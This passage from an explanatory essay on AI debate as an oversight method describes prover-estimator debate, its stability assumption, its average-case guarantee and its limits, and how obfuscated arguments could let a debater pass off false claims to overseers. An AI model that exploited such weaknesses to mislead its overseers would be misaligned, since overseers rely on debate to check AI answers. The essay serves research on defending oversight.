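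Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is *prover-estimator debate*. The prover divides a claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen part until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains if it correctly identifies an error in an estimate and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

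In the prime-number example, the estimator knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but not which, so it can give each range a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If the debate ended there, the prover would gain 0.1 if the range was one of the nine without a factor and lose 0.9 if it was the one with a factor, which averages to zero. To gain on average, the prover would have to know something about where the factor is. The estimator can therefore defeat the false claim without finding the factor.

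### What the guarantee assumes

A true claim can win only if the prover can answer every part correctly and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Fifty of them would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each of the 200 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

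If a proof needs all four of its steps to hold, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails is at most 4%. But a proof with 100 such steps could be certain to fail, because exactly one step might always be wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose this deliberately, because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. This reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. For mathematics, they suggest having debaters supply Lean proofs and reserving the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

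The guarantee also holds only on average, so the verdict on a particular question can still be wrong. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructs it using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The proof's bound on computation grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the researchers have since corrected it. They have not yet tested the protocol with language models.

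Elasky and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments aren't directly a problem for their protocol, because it differs from the one in the theory. Their critic can disagree with an answer without locating the error. But their results suggest that a judge benefits by checking the critic's claims, and a critic who says only that there is an error somewhere gives the judge nothing to check.

### Are short solutions less exposed?

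A solution that stays short when its author spells out every step is less exposed to this problem. A critic can examine all four steps of a four-step proof, and so is less likely to miss an error. Asking for the full argument is useful even if the overseer can't follow all of it, because its length shows how much a critic would have to examine.

A short answer can also summarize a very long argument. "Prime" is one word, but checking every possible factor of a number with hundreds of digits would take too many divisions to carry out. The central idea in the proof of Erdős problem 1196 fits on less than a page, but the proof relies on estimates about primes that take much more work to check.

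An overseer could reject any answer whose full argument is too long for a critic to examine. This would keep out obfuscated arguments, but also correct answers that have no short proof. The overseer could still check some of those answers with a certificate or a Lean proof.
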